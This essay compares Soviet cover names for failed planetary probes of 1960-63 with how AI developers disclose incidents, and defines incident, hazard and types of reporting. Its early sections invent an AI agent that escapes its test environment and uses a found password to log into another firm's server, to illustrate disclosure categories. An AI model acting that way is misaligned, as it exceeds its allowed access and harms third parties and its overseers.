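# Soviet cover names for failed planetary missions, and what they predict about how AI developers disclose incidents

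## Background: planetary launches, satellite tracking and incident reporting

The Soviet Union began launching robotic spacecraft towards Mars and Venus in October 1960. Most of the early attempts failed, and the government did not announce most of the failures. It gave some of the probes that got stuck in Earth orbit a cover name, which is a public name or description that reveals that an object or event exists but hides its purpose. The first cover name was Tyazhely Sputnik ("heavy satellite"), and later failures were given numbers in the Kosmos series of satellites.

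Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) now have to decide whether to disclose their own failures. An AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on a computer by itself, may damage a customer's files or escape its test environment. The developer is often the first to know and sometimes the only one. Does the Soviet Union's habit of hiding failed launches help predict what these companies will admit?

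People who design reporting systems for AI tend to look to other industries for precedents. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, points to aviation and nuclear energy. The Soviet programme is a less obvious model. The comparison is an inference and could easily fail, because a Cold War state is very different from a company that has to worry about customers and courts. But historians now know in some detail what happened on these flights, so we can compare the official account of each launch with what actually happened, which nobody outside an AI company can yet do with its incidents.

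### How a planetary launch worked

These early flights used the four-stage 8K78 rocket, later called the Molniya. Sergei Korolev's design bureau, OKB-1, developed it from an intercontinental ballistic missile. The spaceflight history site Drew Ex Machina gives the launch sequence. The central core and the four boosters around it lit together on the pad. The boosters shut down and fell away after two minutes, and the core ran out of propellant about three minutes later. The third stage then burned for four minutes. About nine minutes after liftoff, the fourth stage and the probe entered a parking orbit, the low Earth orbit where a probe waits before its last rocket stage sends it to another planet.

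The probe and the fourth stage then coasted to the right point above the Earth, where the fourth stage fired. For a Venus launch on 25 August 1962, engineers planned for this last burn to start just under 61 minutes after liftoff and run for 240 seconds, according to space writer Andrew LePage's *If at first you don’t succeed… (part 2)*.

Korolev's engineers had originally planned a direct ascent, in which the rocket keeps firing until the probe is on its way, as with the first Soviet Moon probes. They switched to stopping in a parking orbit after theoretical studies at the end of 1958. The Space Review's *The beginnings of planetary exploration* explains that this stop allows longer and more flexible launch windows and tolerates a less accurate rocket. It also wastes less energy fighting gravity, so the same launcher can send a heavier probe.

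However, the fourth stage now had to start its engine after tens of minutes of weightlessness, which nobody had yet done. Liquid propellant does not stay at the bottom of its tank in weightlessness, so four small solid-fuel motors had to push the stage forward and settle the propellant before the main engine lit. In August 1962 only three of the four fired. The stage tumbled, the main engine ran for 45 seconds, and the probe stayed in Earth orbit.

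Most of the mass that reached parking orbit was the rocket stage meant to send the probe to its planet. On the flight of 12 February 1961, which did leave for Venus, the load in parking orbit weighed 6,475 kilograms and the probe weighed 643.5 kilograms. When the last burn failed, the unused stage and the probe stayed in Earth orbit as an unusually heavy object.

The timing of launches was also hard to disguise. A rocket of a given power can reach Mars or Venus only when the planets are suitably placed, which happens for a few weeks roughly every 26 months for Mars and every 19 months for Venus. In 1960 the Mars window opened on 20 September and was at its best a week later, but neither the rocket nor the probe was ready. Each day of delay raised the energy the rocket needed, so the engineers kept removing equipment until the 650-kilogram probe had 10 kilograms left for scientific instruments.

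The Venus window that followed opened on 15 January 1961, and the February launch went up with three days left. In 1962 the Venus window fell in August and September and the Mars window in October and November, according to Drew Ex Machina's *You Can't Fail Unless You Try*. Any competent astronomer abroad could work out such dates, so when a heavy Soviet satellite appeared during a window and did nothing in particular, Western observers guessed that it was a failed planetary probe. When a probe failed to leave orbit on 4 February 1961, they suspected a failed Venus attempt almost from the start, according to The Space Review.

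### What outsiders could see

A launch could fail before it reached orbit or after, and the difference mattered a great deal for secrecy.

The first Mars launch, on 10 October 1960, failed during ascent. Vibrations upset the rocket's pitch control, it veered off course, and its engine shut down 309 seconds after liftoff. The vehicle climbed to about 120 kilometres and came down in eastern Siberia, leaving no satellite to track and no wreckage outside Soviet territory. The second Mars rocket also failed during ascent four days later. The public learned of both failures only in June 1963, when American intelligence agencies released the information. According to The Space Review, the Soviet authorities did not acknowledge the losses even then.

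A stranded probe, one that reached parking orbit but never left it, was much more conspicuous. It circled the Earth about every hour and a half, usually in an orbit inclined 65 degrees to the equator, which took it over most of the inhabited world. The probe launched on 4 February 1961 stayed up for 22 days. Others lasted only two or three days, but still completed many orbits. In October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, the fourth stage of a Mars rocket exploded in orbit and broke up with its probe into about two dozen pieces. The American early-warning radar network for incoming missiles detected them.

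The United States put a radar at Diyarbakir in eastern Turkey to watch a Soviet missile range. The CIA's *The Diyarbkir Radar* describes how analysts later also used its data to tell when a launch had put up a satellite, calculate the satellite's orbit, and estimate how the booster had performed. Civilians could do some tracking too. The 76-metre radio telescope at Jodrell Bank in England followed the first Soviet Moon probes in 1959.

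The two cases differed most for the general public. Intelligence agencies saw a good deal of both, so a rocket lost over Siberia was much less of a secret to the CIA than to newspaper readers. *U.S. Intelligence and the Soviet Space Program* (Richelson, 2015), a collection of declassified records, lists Soviet launches, "successes as well as failures", among the regular targets of American collection. That collection drew on satellite photographs, intercepted communications and radar in countries such as Turkey and Iran. American intercepts of Soviet space vehicles had begun in 1957, according to The Space Review.

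Outside detection is the discovery of a failure by someone the responsible organisation does not control. It does not always make the failure public, because the party that detects it may prefer to say nothing. In September 1962 the acting head of American intelligence sent President Kennedy a fact sheet on failed Soviet probes. His covering memo passed on a worry that publishing it would draw press attention to how much the United States knew. For a while, both governments had reasons to keep the same failures from the public.

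### TASS and the official news

Official launch news came only from the state news agency TASS (the Telegraph Agency of the Soviet Union). Soviet readers learned of the 4 October 1957 launch of Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, from a terse TASS release, published in Pravda as *Announcement of the First Satellite* (1957). The historian Asif Siddiqi writes in *Cosmic Contradictions* (2011) that the release gave extensive technical data on the satellite and its path but left out who had built it, what rocket had carried it and where it had been launched.

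TASS published these texts under its name, but people inside the missile industry largely controlled them. In the early 1960s, Iurii Mozzhorin, deputy director of a defence ministry institute that mainly studied nuclear missiles, was responsible for drafting them. The Military-Industrial Commission, the government body that oversaw the arms industry, had to approve the communiqué on every space event. Before Yuri Gagarin's flight in April 1961, the first human spaceflight, radio and television stations and TASS received three envelopes. One was for complete success, one for the cosmonaut's death, and one for an emergency landing on foreign territory. The editors had orders to open the one that applied and destroy the others.

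Soviet officials could draft an announcement of bad news when they thought they might need one, for example if a cosmonaut landed abroad, which would have been very hard to deny. They saw no such need when a rocket failed to reach orbit, and Siddiqi found that they never announced these failures.

A probe stranded in Earth orbit was more awkward because foreign radar operators were already tracking it. The government could admit the failure, say nothing, or have TASS announce a satellite under a cover name. Using a cover name disclosed only what outsiders could measure themselves, such as the orbit, and withheld the one fact they had to infer, the probe's intended destination.

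### Incidents, near misses and disclosure

The vocabulary for AI failures is newer and less settled. An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm or breaks a limit set for it. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. If an AI agent deletes a hospital's appointment records, that is an incident, but if an access rule blocks the delete command, that is a near miss. Some events are both. An agent that escapes its test environment without damaging anything has broken a limit and come close to doing harm.

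The nearest thing to an official international definition is narrower. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025), a report for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), counts an event as an AI incident only if the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to actual harm. The harm may be injury to people, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. An event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to such harm is an "AI hazard". This category is broader than near misses because it can include a dangerous flaw that nobody has yet triggered.

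Under this definition the escaped agent is a hazard, so a developer whose agents broke out of their test environments every month could truthfully say it had no AI incidents all year. Anyone comparing companies' records has to check which definition each company uses.

To tell the types of disclosure apart, suppose the escaped agent finds a password and logs in to another firm's server. The developer notices this in its own records and describes it in the model's system card, a document published with the model that covers its tests and known failures. This is voluntary disclosure, which means telling the public or a regulator about an incident without a legal duty to do so.

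Now suppose the developer publishes an account only after the other firm spots the strange login and complains. This is prompted disclosure, which is still voluntary but comes only after an outsider has found the incident or asked about it. Even if the two accounts matched word for word, the prompted one would be much weaker evidence of the developer's habits, because it doesn't show whether the developer would have disclosed the incident if nobody had noticed.

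Had the agent stayed on the developer's own machines, the public would have found hardly any trace of the incident, as with a rocket lost over Siberia. Once an agent logs in to someone else's server, an outsider holds part of the evidence, as foreign radar operators did when a probe was stranded.

Under mandatory reporting, a law specifies which incidents a developer must report, to whom and how soon. If the login met the legal threshold, the developer would have to file a report even if no one had complained. California, New York and Illinois have such laws for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. In these laws, a reportable event is called a "critical safety incident."

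*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries and identifies seven dimensions of a reporting system, including whether reporting is mandatory, whether the risk has turned into harm, whether the person reporting stays anonymous, and who receives the report. The last matters most for a comparison with the Soviet Union, because a developer can disclose an incident to one audience and withhold it from another.

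The Frontier Model Forum, whose members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, separates two of these audiences. Information sharing is a continuing exchange in several directions among developers and sometimes researchers and governments. In March 2025 the member companies signed a voluntary agreement to share three kinds of information: weaknesses in models and their safeguards, threats from outside attackers, and model capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Under such an agreement, the developer in the invented case might tell its rivals how the agent got the password so that they could fix the same weakness.

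In incident reporting, information goes one way, from a company to a designated authority, after an event that meets set criteria. The developer's formal notice to a state agency about the login would be an example. A law usually requires such reports, though a company may also report voluntarily. The Frontier Model Forum plays no part in mandatory reporting, according to its slides for a May 2026 workshop at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

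Information reported through either channel may not reach the public. The developer has to publish it, for example by including the login in a system card, or the authority has to release what it received.

The Forum prefers voluntary sharing of near misses to mandatory reporting. It argues that broad mandates would overwhelm regulators with trivial notices, and that companies will share less if sharing can trigger a legal obligation. The second point is plausible, since people withhold information that may later count against them. But the Forum represents the companies that would have to report, and under its preferred arrangement a company could disclose a serious near miss to five competitors and nobody else.

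Public records of AI incidents have the same gap. Perset and colleagues report that, as of March 2025, the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor database found its cases by scanning reputable news outlets. An incident that a company had mentioned only to its rivals, or to a regulator that kept the report confidential, would not appear there unless the press reported it. The OECD also planned to accept direct submissions, but these would capture such an incident only if someone who knew of it chose to submit it.

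## 1960 to 1962: unannounced failures and Tyazhely Sputnik

Between October 1960 and November 1962, the Soviet Union launched ten planetary probes, five towards Mars and five towards Venus. Two never reached orbit, six were stranded in parking orbit, and two left Earth orbit. Soviet officials announced the two that left as planetary missions. They gave one stranded probe the cover name Tyazhely Sputnik and did not announce the other seven launches.

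| Launch date | Target | How far it got | Soviet announcement | Name in the West |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 October 1960 | Mars | Failed during ascent | None | No satellite to name |
| 14 October 1960 | Mars | Failed during ascent | None | No satellite to name |
| 4 February 1961 | Venus | Parking orbit, 22 days | Tyazhely Sputnik, a test of a heavy satellite | Sputnik 7 |
| 12 February 1961 | Venus | Left the Earth, fell silent within days | A station bound for Venus, launched from a heavy satellite | Sputnik 8, later Venera 1 |
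| 25 August 1962 | Venus | Parking orbit, 3 days | None | Sputnik 19 |
| 1 September 1962 | Venus | Parking orbit, 5 days | None | Sputnik 20 |
| 12 September 1962 | Venus | Parking orbit, 2 days | None | Sputnik 21 |
| 24 October 1962 | Mars | Parking orbit, broke up, 5 days | None | Sputnik 22 |
| 1 November 1962 | Mars | Left the Earth, fell silent in March 1963 | Mars 1 | Mars 1 |
| 4 November 1962 | Mars | Parking orbit, last pieces fell in January 1963 | None | Sputnik 24 |

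The Soviet authorities did not acknowledge the October 1960 losses even after American officials had made them public. According to Drew Ex Machina, they also never announced the launches of 25 August, 1 September and 24 October 1962. The probes of 12 September and 4 November 1962 have a Western number but no Soviet name, which is less direct evidence that they were not announced either.

American trackers improvised the Western numbers by continuing the Sputnik count, because they needed names for the objects. They first listed the probe of 25 August as Sputnik 23 and later changed it to Sputnik 19.

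### October 1960: two lost rockets and a rumour

The rocket's third stage failed on both Mars launches in October 1960, so foreigners had no satellite to ask about.

A rumour appeared anyway in December, when The Press' *Man-in-Space Failure?* (1960) told readers in Christchurch, New Zealand, about a Soviet launch with a man aboard. The story came from Berne and cited foreign diplomats in Switzerland who had contacts in Moscow. They said that the capsule failed to separate from the rocket and the whole vehicle disintegrated. The launch supposedly coincided with one of Nikita Khrushchev's appearances at the United Nations in New York. According to the diplomats, Khrushchev then went home and rebuked Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, the commander of the rocket forces, so severely that Nedelin killed himself.

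Hardly any of this was true. Nedelin died on 24 October 1960 when a military missile exploded on its launch pad, and no cosmonaut had yet flown. But Khrushchev was in New York on 10 October, when the first Mars rocket failed. Based only on these dates, one guess is that the diplomats had heard of a real failure during his visit and someone who repeated the story added a cosmonaut.

### The heavy satellite of 4 February 1961

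The engineers prepared the first Venus probe in a hurry. It reached the Baikonur launch site in Soviet Kazakhstan on New Year's Day 1961 without many of its factory tests, and they spent most of January dealing with the resulting problems. It lifted off at 4:18 a.m. Moscow time on 4 February, according to Drew Ex Machina. The third stage, which had failed twice in October, worked this time. The fourth stage and the probe entered an orbit between 224 and 328 kilometres above the Earth.

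The last burn did not happen. Sven Grahn, in *Jodrell Bank's role in early space tracking activities*, traces the failure to a converter that powered a timer. The timer was supposed to fire the small motors that settle the propellant. Without power, it did not fire them, and the main engine did not start. The designers had not built the converter to work in a vacuum. They found the mistake quickly and had a temporary fix on the next rocket when it rolled out to the pad a week later.

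That left 6,483 kilograms of hardware in orbit, most of it the unused rocket stage. Nobody had put so heavy an object there before.

The State Commission, the officials and engineers in charge of the launch, reportedly met two hours after liftoff to decide whether to tell the public. Nikolai Kamanin, the air force general responsible for cosmonaut training, was in favour. He reasoned that even with the probe stranded, the flight had shown that the new rocket could deliver an eight-tonne thermonuclear warhead anywhere on the planet. Korolev and others preferred to keep quiet. They expected foreigners to mistake the object for a spy satellite or a failed attempt to put a man in orbit.

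By the next day Kamanin had his announcement, but TASS described a heavy satellite and did not mention Venus. According to The Space Review, the Soviet authorities claimed that the flight was meant only to address the problems of orbiting heavy payloads, and that it had successfully completed its mission after one orbit.

The weight was a real record, but the authorities did not mention that it included a rocket stage that should have used up its propellant and left orbit. They also did not mention the probe, its destination or the engine that had not started.

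But the claim of success was false. On the Venus launches of 1962, the last burn was due about an hour after liftoff, and an orbit of this kind takes about an hour and a half. If the schedule in February 1961 was similar, the engineers knew the burn had failed before the satellite finished the one orbit that supposedly completed its mission. A cover name can work by omission alone, but here officials also made up a purpose for the flight and announced that they had achieved it.

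### What the West made of it

Six staff members of the Royal Observatory in Edinburgh saw the satellite low in the northern sky, according to The Press' *Russia's Sputnik* (1961). Many Western observers suspected a failed Venus probe, but a rumour spread in the European press that the Soviet Union had tried and failed to put a cosmonaut into orbit.

The rumour that the satellite carried a person was wrong but reasonable. *Soviet Satellites and Space Ships* (Aleksandrov and Federov, 1962), a Soviet Academy of Sciences book that the US Air Force translated, describes the spacecraft that preceded the first human flight. One of them, launched in August 1960, weighed 4,600 kilograms and brought two dogs, Belka and Strelka, back alive. Less than six months later, the Soviet Union announced a satellite almost two tonnes heavier and gave no purpose for it other than its weight.

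Leonid Sedov, an academician who often spoke publicly for the Soviet space programme, told Pravda that foreign stories of a human being on the satellite "do not accord with reality", and that it carried no animals either. Both statements were true, but Sedov did not explain what the satellite did carry, so he could correct the rumour without contradicting the official account.

Korolev had therefore been right to expect rumours about a cosmonaut, but keeping quiet might not have prevented them. The story from Berne had spread two months earlier without any announcement from TASS.

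Around 10 February, the Edinburgh observatory received an "indirect report" from Moscow that the satellite would burn up very soon, possibly that day. On 2 March, NASA announced in Washington that the satellite had burned up on 26 February, about when trackers had originally predicted, according to The Press' *Sputnik VII Burns Up* (1961). NASA added that another object, which had apparently broken off or been ejected, was still in orbit.

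One piece of the probe survived, a small metal globe that the engineers had meant to deliver to Venus and had protected against the heat of entering the planet's atmosphere. Inside it was a medal showing a diagram of the solar system. The engineers assumed that the globe had sunk in the ocean, but in 1963 a boy swimming in a Siberian river hurt his foot on it and took it home. His father opened it, found the medal and handed it to the police, who passed it to the KGB. It eventually reached Korolev, who gave it to his deputy Boris Chertok, and Chertok told the story in his memoirs decades later. The best physical evidence of Tyazhely Sputnik's destination had landed inside the Soviet Union, where the authorities could collect it.

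### Venera 1 and the launch platform

The second Venus probe lifted off on 12 February 1961, and this time the fourth stage worked. Two days later, the Soviet Georgian newspaper Zaria Vostoka printed the TASS communiqué on its front page as *Запуск космической ракеты к планете Венера* (1961) ("Launch of a Space Rocket to the Planet Venus").

TASS reported that an improved multistage rocket had put a heavy artificial satellite into Earth orbit, and that on the same day a guided space rocket had launched from the satellite and put an automatic interplanetary station on a path to Venus.

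This description of the flight was accurate but odd, because TASS had counted the fourth stage twice. The "heavy satellite" was the fourth stage with the probe attached, the same combination that had failed to leave orbit on 4 February. The "guided space rocket" that took off from it was the same fourth stage with its engine running.

The description was also consistent with the earlier story. If a heavy satellite was a platform for launching space rockets, the one launched by itself eight days before could pass for a test of the platform, so TASS did not have to withdraw anything. Its drafters may have chosen the wording for this reason, or because launching a rocket from orbit was impressive news.

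The communiqué gave the weight of the station, 643.5 kilograms, but left out the weight of the heavy satellite, 6,475 kilograms. That was only eight kilograms less than the satellite of 4 February, so anyone who saw the two figures together could have guessed that the Soviet Union had launched the same kind of machine twice.

TASS called the flight the first interplanetary route to the planets of the solar system. It did not mention that three earlier attempts had failed to get a probe away from the Earth. On the same front page, Professor V. D. Kupradze of the Georgian Academy of Sciences mocked American boasts about closing the gap in space within two years. He thought that even decades would no longer be enough. That would have been harder to say if readers had known about the failures.

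TASS gave foreigners details they could check about the flight that worked. It published the station's radio frequency, 922.8 megahertz, which no earlier Soviet announcement had listed as a spacecraft's telemetry frequency. It also gave the station's position at noon Moscow time on launch day, 126,300 kilometres above a point in the Indian Ocean east of Sri Lanka. TASS published similar figures for a Moon probe in 1963, which Grahn reads as an invitation to radio observatories to confirm the Soviet claim independently.

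Even then, TASS did not disclose that the engineers intended the probe to hit Venus. Soviet media wrote only of reaching the planet's neighbourhood. A hit was unlikely, because nobody knew the distance from the Earth to the Sun precisely enough to aim that well. By not mentioning the planned impact, officials made sure that a near pass would look like a success.

The probe, which only later became known as Venera 1, had its last good radio session on 17 February. Because the Soviet Union had already announced the flight to Venus, it could not hide the loss. Officials said publicly that they could not rule out sabotage during assembly, although the engineers traced the failure to a faulty timer, according to The Space Review. Moscow asked the Jodrell Bank observatory to listen for the probe in May, when it was due to pass Venus. The observatory picked up some unidentified signals and sent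 them to Moscow for analysis, but Soviet officials never claimed to have regained contact. Two Soviet scientists spent a week there in June and heard nothing from the probe.

Aleksandrov and Federov gave Soviet readers a more favourable account. They wrote that the station passed within 100,000 kilometres of Venus in the second half of May, and they presented this as proof of accurate guidance. Their chapter on the flight does not mention that the station had been silent for three months by then.

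They also presented launching from a satellite as an engineering principle, crediting it with advantages that came from the parking orbit. They described the 12 February launch as the first of a guided craft from a satellite onto an interplanetary path. No earlier attempt appears in the chapter.

But they told readers when such an attempt could have happened. They wrote that Venus launch periods came 19 months apart and that one fell at the end of 1960 and the beginning of 1961. The heavy satellite of 4 February was launched in the middle of that period. The next period was due in late summer 1962.

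### Six launches in the autumn of 1962

Korolev's bureau had six new probes ready for the 1962 launch windows, three for Venus and three for Mars. They weighed about a tonne each and shared most of their equipment. Two of the Venus probes and one of the Mars probes were meant to land, and the other three were meant to fly past.

The Americans were also trying to reach Venus, and they did so publicly. Their first probe, Mariner 1, veered off course on 22 July, and a safety officer destroyed the rocket less than five minutes after launch. Mariner 2 launched successfully on 27 August, two days after the first Soviet attempt of the season had ended with its fourth stage tumbling in Earth orbit. Mariner 2 passed Venus on 14 December and measured the planet's temperature.

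The other two Soviet Venus probes also failed. On 1 September a fuel valve failed to open and the fourth stage's engine never received the command to fire. On 12 September a small steering engine on the third stage exploded just after the rocket reached orbit. The fourth stage survived the explosion, but then a pump failed and its engine ran for only a fraction of a second.

The Mars launches coincided with the Cuban Missile Crisis. After the fourth stage blew up on 24 October, the engineers moved the next rocket to the pad. On 27 October the military put the launch site on alert, and workers left the Mars probes to prepare nuclear missiles. Standing orders required them to replace the Mars rocket on the pad with a missile. The crisis eased the next day, after many hours of telephone calls between the launch site and Moscow, and the Mars launch went ahead three days late.

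That probe left Earth orbit on 1 November. Soviet authorities announced it as Mars 1, and Soviet media described its mission and equipment at length. The last of the six rockets launched on 4 November and shook so violently during ascent that it apparently dislodged the fuse for igniting the fourth stage. Its probe stayed in parking orbit, and TASS did not even give it a cover name.

These last three launches took place within eleven days, on the same type of rocket, and were all aimed at Mars. Officials publicised Mars 1, which left Earth orbit, and kept quiet about the two that did not. Publicising Mars 1 revealed the Mars programme, so they must have kept quiet about the other two to hide the failures.

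### Why only one failure got a name

The Soviet silence about the October 1960 launches is the easiest to explain. Nothing had reached orbit, so an announcement would have revealed a failure for no gain. This is an inference from the circumstances, but it needs little support.

The evidence for February 1961 is better, though secondhand. Kamanin and Korolev reportedly disagreed in the State Commission about what foreigners would think. Kamanin wanted them to notice the rocket's power, while Korolev worried about what they would imagine was on board. Neither is reported to have argued that the public was owed an account of the flight. It is unclear from the report who settled the disagreement or who thought of presenting the failure as a satellite test.

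Outside detection may have made Soviet officials more likely to announce Tyazhely Sputnik in 1961, but it cannot be the whole explanation. The object was large, observers could see it from Edinburgh, and it stayed in orbit for 22 days. However, Western trackers also found the five probes stranded in 1962, and Soviet officials acknowledged none of them. Most of those probes fell within five days, which might have made silence easier, but parts of the one launched on 4 November stayed in orbit for weeks longer than Tyazhely Sputnik had.

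Drew Ex Machina records the silence of autumn 1962 without giving a reason, so the reason has to be inferred. A likely one is that the weight of a satellite no longer impressed anybody. In February 1961 officials could present a stranded probe as a weight record and a hint about warheads. Eighteen months later they had already made that point, and another heavy satellite would have added little.

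The cover name that had explained away the first failure was also no longer useful after the Venera 1 announcement. Before 12 February 1961, a heavy satellite could have been almost anything. TASS then described one as the craft from which a rocket had set off for Venus. Announcing a heavy satellite by itself in late August 1962, during a Venus launch period that readers of Aleksandrov and Federov could work out for themselves, would have led people to ask where the rocket was and given away the new failure.

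Competition probably mattered as well. In February 1961 nobody else had tried to reach Venus. By September 1962 Mariner 2 was on its way there, and admitting to a stranded Soviet probe, even indirectly, would have drawn attention to an American lead. But officials also had slightly more reason to disclose such launches, because by August 1962 international agreements required the Soviet Union to announce them, according to Drew Ex Machina. Officials who stayed silent were now breaking a commitment as well as hiding a failure.

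Aleksandrov and Federov could admit a failure. In May 1960 the Soviet Union launched an unmanned prototype of its crewed spacecraft. When controllers tried to bring it down, a fault in the orientation system pointed the braking engine the wrong way, and the firing raised the top of the orbit from 369 to 690 kilometres. They describe this plainly, including the faulty instrument, though they list the flight's achievements at greater length.

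The difference may be that the Soviet Union had already announced that spacecraft and what it was for, so foreign trackers could measure its change of orbit and compare it with the stated purpose. With the planetary probes, officials could wait to see whether the fourth stage fired before revealing that a planet was the target. By waiting, they could admit to a satellite without admitting to a failed mission, but they needed a name that did not suggest a rocket meant to leave Earth orbit. In the autumn of 1962 they had not yet begun using such a name for stranded planetary probes.

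## 1962 to 1991: exposure abroad, the Kosmos label and the end of the policy

Soviet silence about stranded probes worked only if foreigners kept quiet too, and the Americans stopped doing so on 1 September 1962. That day, as the season's second Venus probe failed, American sources disclosed that the Soviet Union had tried to reach Venus a week earlier and that three fragments of the spacecraft were orbiting the Earth. Fourteen months later, Soviet officials began giving stranded probes Kosmos numbers. The last Soviet planetary probe to get stuck in Earth orbit, in 1972, also received one.

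### The American list of September 1962

On 4 September the chairmen of the two space committees in Congress, Senator Robert Kerr and Representative George Miller, wrote to James Webb, the head of NASA. They praised Soviet achievements but complained that the Soviet refusal to admit failures detracted from them. They asked Webb to tell their committees and the public whatever the government knew about failed Soviet planetary probes.

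Webb answered the next day. According to NASA's chronology *Astronautical and Aeronautical Events of 1962*, he listed six launches: the two Mars attempts of October 1960, the two Venus attempts of February 1961, and the Venus attempts of 25 August and 1 September 1962.

Webb's list matches historians' later record launch for launch, including the two Mars rockets that never reached orbit. His letter disclosed those two losses nine months before June 1963, the disclosure date given in The Space Review's history of the first planetary launches.

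The US government deliberately publicized the failures abroad. On 6 September its foreign broadcaster, the Voice of America, began reporting them and sent the announcement to newspapers around the world.

Miller had his own reason to want the list. In August two cosmonauts had been in orbit at the same time, and some senators were demanding a much larger military space programme. Miller told the press on 3 September that the agitation "borders on panic", and three days later he defended the civilian programme in the House. A list of Soviet failures would have helped him, although it is only an inference from the dates that he wanted it for this purpose.

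When reporters asked whether NASA would now publish Soviet failures regularly, it said the letter was "an exception to a continuing policy" of withholding such information. American officials had known about the October 1960 failures for some time and published them when Congress asked. Soviet officials therefore could not tell which failures the Americans would publish next, or when.

The publicity did not immediately change Soviet practice. Three more planetary probes got stuck in parking orbit that autumn, followed by an unmanned Moon lander on 4 January 1963, and TASS announced none of them. Soviet officials hoped nobody would mention these objects, according to The Space Review's *Lies, damned lies, and cover stories*, but American radars tracked them and the New York Times reported them as failed Soviet missions.

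### Pressure at the United Nations

The United Nations gave the Americans a more formal way to complain. In December 1961 the General Assembly had unanimously adopted an American proposal for a public register of space launches. The resolution called on states to promptly report anything they launched "into orbit or beyond".

The resolution was a request, and it did not specify what a state had to report. Drew Ex Machina therefore goes too far for 1962 when it describes announcing such launches as a requirement of international agreements. A binding treaty, the United Nations' *Convention on registration of objects launched into outer space* (1976), came into force only that year. It counts a launch vehicle and its parts as space objects, so it covers an abandoned fourth stage as well as the probe attached to it.

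The United States was the first government to get into trouble over the register. The State Department's *U.N. Registration of U.S. Space Launches* (1962), a secret memo to the White House, explains that the first American list, filed in February 1962, included only objects still in orbit on the reporting date. Officials had chosen this format so they could discreetly leave out military satellites with short flights.

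In March, the Soviet Union filed a list of everything it had successfully put into space since Sputnik. It could do this without admitting a failure, because the only probe it had stranded in Earth orbit so far was Tyazhely Sputnik, which TASS had already announced as a success.

Soviet diplomats then attacked the American list as incomplete, and newspapers in the United States and abroad joined in. Within three months, the State and Defense Departments agreed to report short-lived satellites and even launches that failed to reach orbit, though they still planned to withhold the dates when satellites came down. NASA warned that the departments would struggle to justify that omission.

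By May 1962 the Soviet Union had pushed the United States into fuller disclosure by insisting on a complete register of launches, but from August it had launches of its own that it did not want to register. UNOOSA's *Information Furnished in Conformity with General Assembly Resolution 1721 B (XVI)* (1962) records that the Soviet mission to the United Nations sent an update on 21 December covering launches up to 1 November. Four Soviet probes had failed to leave Earth orbit between August and then. The update must have left them out, because the Americans were still complaining about their absence in June 1963.

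Soviet scientists took the same position at a conference in Warsaw. On 3 June 1963 Anatoli Blagonravov, the head of the Soviet delegation, summarised his country's space activities in 1962. He counted 12 Kosmos satellites, two crewed spacecraft, 71 small research rockets and one interplanetary probe, Mars 1. He openly explained that a fault in the probe's orientation system had turned its antenna away from the Earth and cut off contact. But he left out the five planetary probes that never got away from the Earth that year.

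The American complaint came three days later, during a dispute over Project West Ford, a US Air Force experiment that had just put a belt of tiny copper wires into orbit to reflect radio signals. Many astronomers objected to the project, and the Soviet ambassador asked the UN Secretary-General, U Thant, to circulate a TASS article attacking it.

Adlai Stevenson, the American ambassador, replied in a letter to U Thant on 6 June. NASA's *Astronautics and Aeronautics, 1963* (2023) summarises the letter. Stevenson defended West Ford and pointed out that the Soviet Union had failed to register six vehicles that had reached orbit. He gave their launch dates, from 25 August 1962 to 4 January 1963. He also repeated an accusation that the Soviet Union had concealed four high-altitude nuclear tests in 1961.

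The Soviet government replied in a tone that a State Department paper from that year calls hostile. The complaint was harder to ignore than a newspaper story because it named specific dates, it went to every member of the organisation's space committee, and Soviet diplomats had themselves insisted on a complete register the year before.

### Kosmos 21

By then Soviet officials had a suitable name, Kosmos. They had created the label in October 1961 for a modest programme of upper-atmosphere research, and decided at the same time to use it for Zenit-2, a secret satellite for photographing foreign territory. The first Kosmos satellite went up on 16 March 1962, and TASS published a long list of scientific aims for the series.

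After that, TASS typically gave only the launch date, the initial orbit and an assurance that the equipment was working. The Space Review quotes an archival document in which officials use the word "camouflaging" for putting military satellites under the Kosmos name. A spy satellite was already flying under that name by 27 September 1962, when a Zenit-2 was launched as Kosmos 9, but the probes stranded that autumn got no name.

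The first deep-space failure to get a Kosmos number was a test flight in November 1963. Korolev's bureau had designed a new family of Mars and Venus probes and wanted to test the design before the 1964 launch windows. On 4 November, a week before the launch, the Communist Party's Central Committee approved two TASS announcements, according to Drew Ex Machina's *The Soviet Zond Missions of 1963-65*. If the craft left Earth orbit, TASS would call it Zond 1 (*zond* means "probe"). If it remained in orbit, TASS would call it another Kosmos satellite.

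TASS had also prepared alternative announcements for Gagarin's flight in 1961. Those for a bad outcome reported it truthfully, but this time the announcement for failure hid it.

The rocket lifted off on 11 November. About 22 minutes later the fourth stage lost control of its orientation and stopped sending data. The stage was pointing in the wrong direction when its engine eventually fired. TASS announced the spacecraft as Kosmos 21, and it fell out of orbit three days later.

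Historians still disagree about what Kosmos 21 was for. The Space Review calls it a failed lunar flyby. Drew Ex Machina describes it as a lightened version of a Venus lander, meant to travel 12 to 16 million kilometres from the Earth and return after five or six months. It would then have dropped a capsule into the Earth's atmosphere at more than 11.5 kilometres per second to imitate an arrival at Venus. The second account is more convincing because it gives the spacecraft's serial number and fits the test programme the government approved in March 1963.

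To explain why officials gave up their silence at this point, The Space Review mentions the growing number of dead spacecraft in orbit, the pressure to register launches and a wish to avoid further publicity. Drew Ex Machina likewise points to diplomatic and public relations trouble over the 1962 failures.

The timing suggests that the United Nations mattered more than the newspapers. Officials named none of the four spacecraft that got stuck after Webb's letter, but they named the first one that got stuck after Stevenson's. This is a single case, and Stevenson's complaint relied on the same American tracking as the newspaper stories, so the two kinds of pressure are hard to separate. Still, a Kosmos number solved the diplomatic problem, because it let the Soviet Union report an object's launch date and orbit to the United Nations without mentioning Venus.

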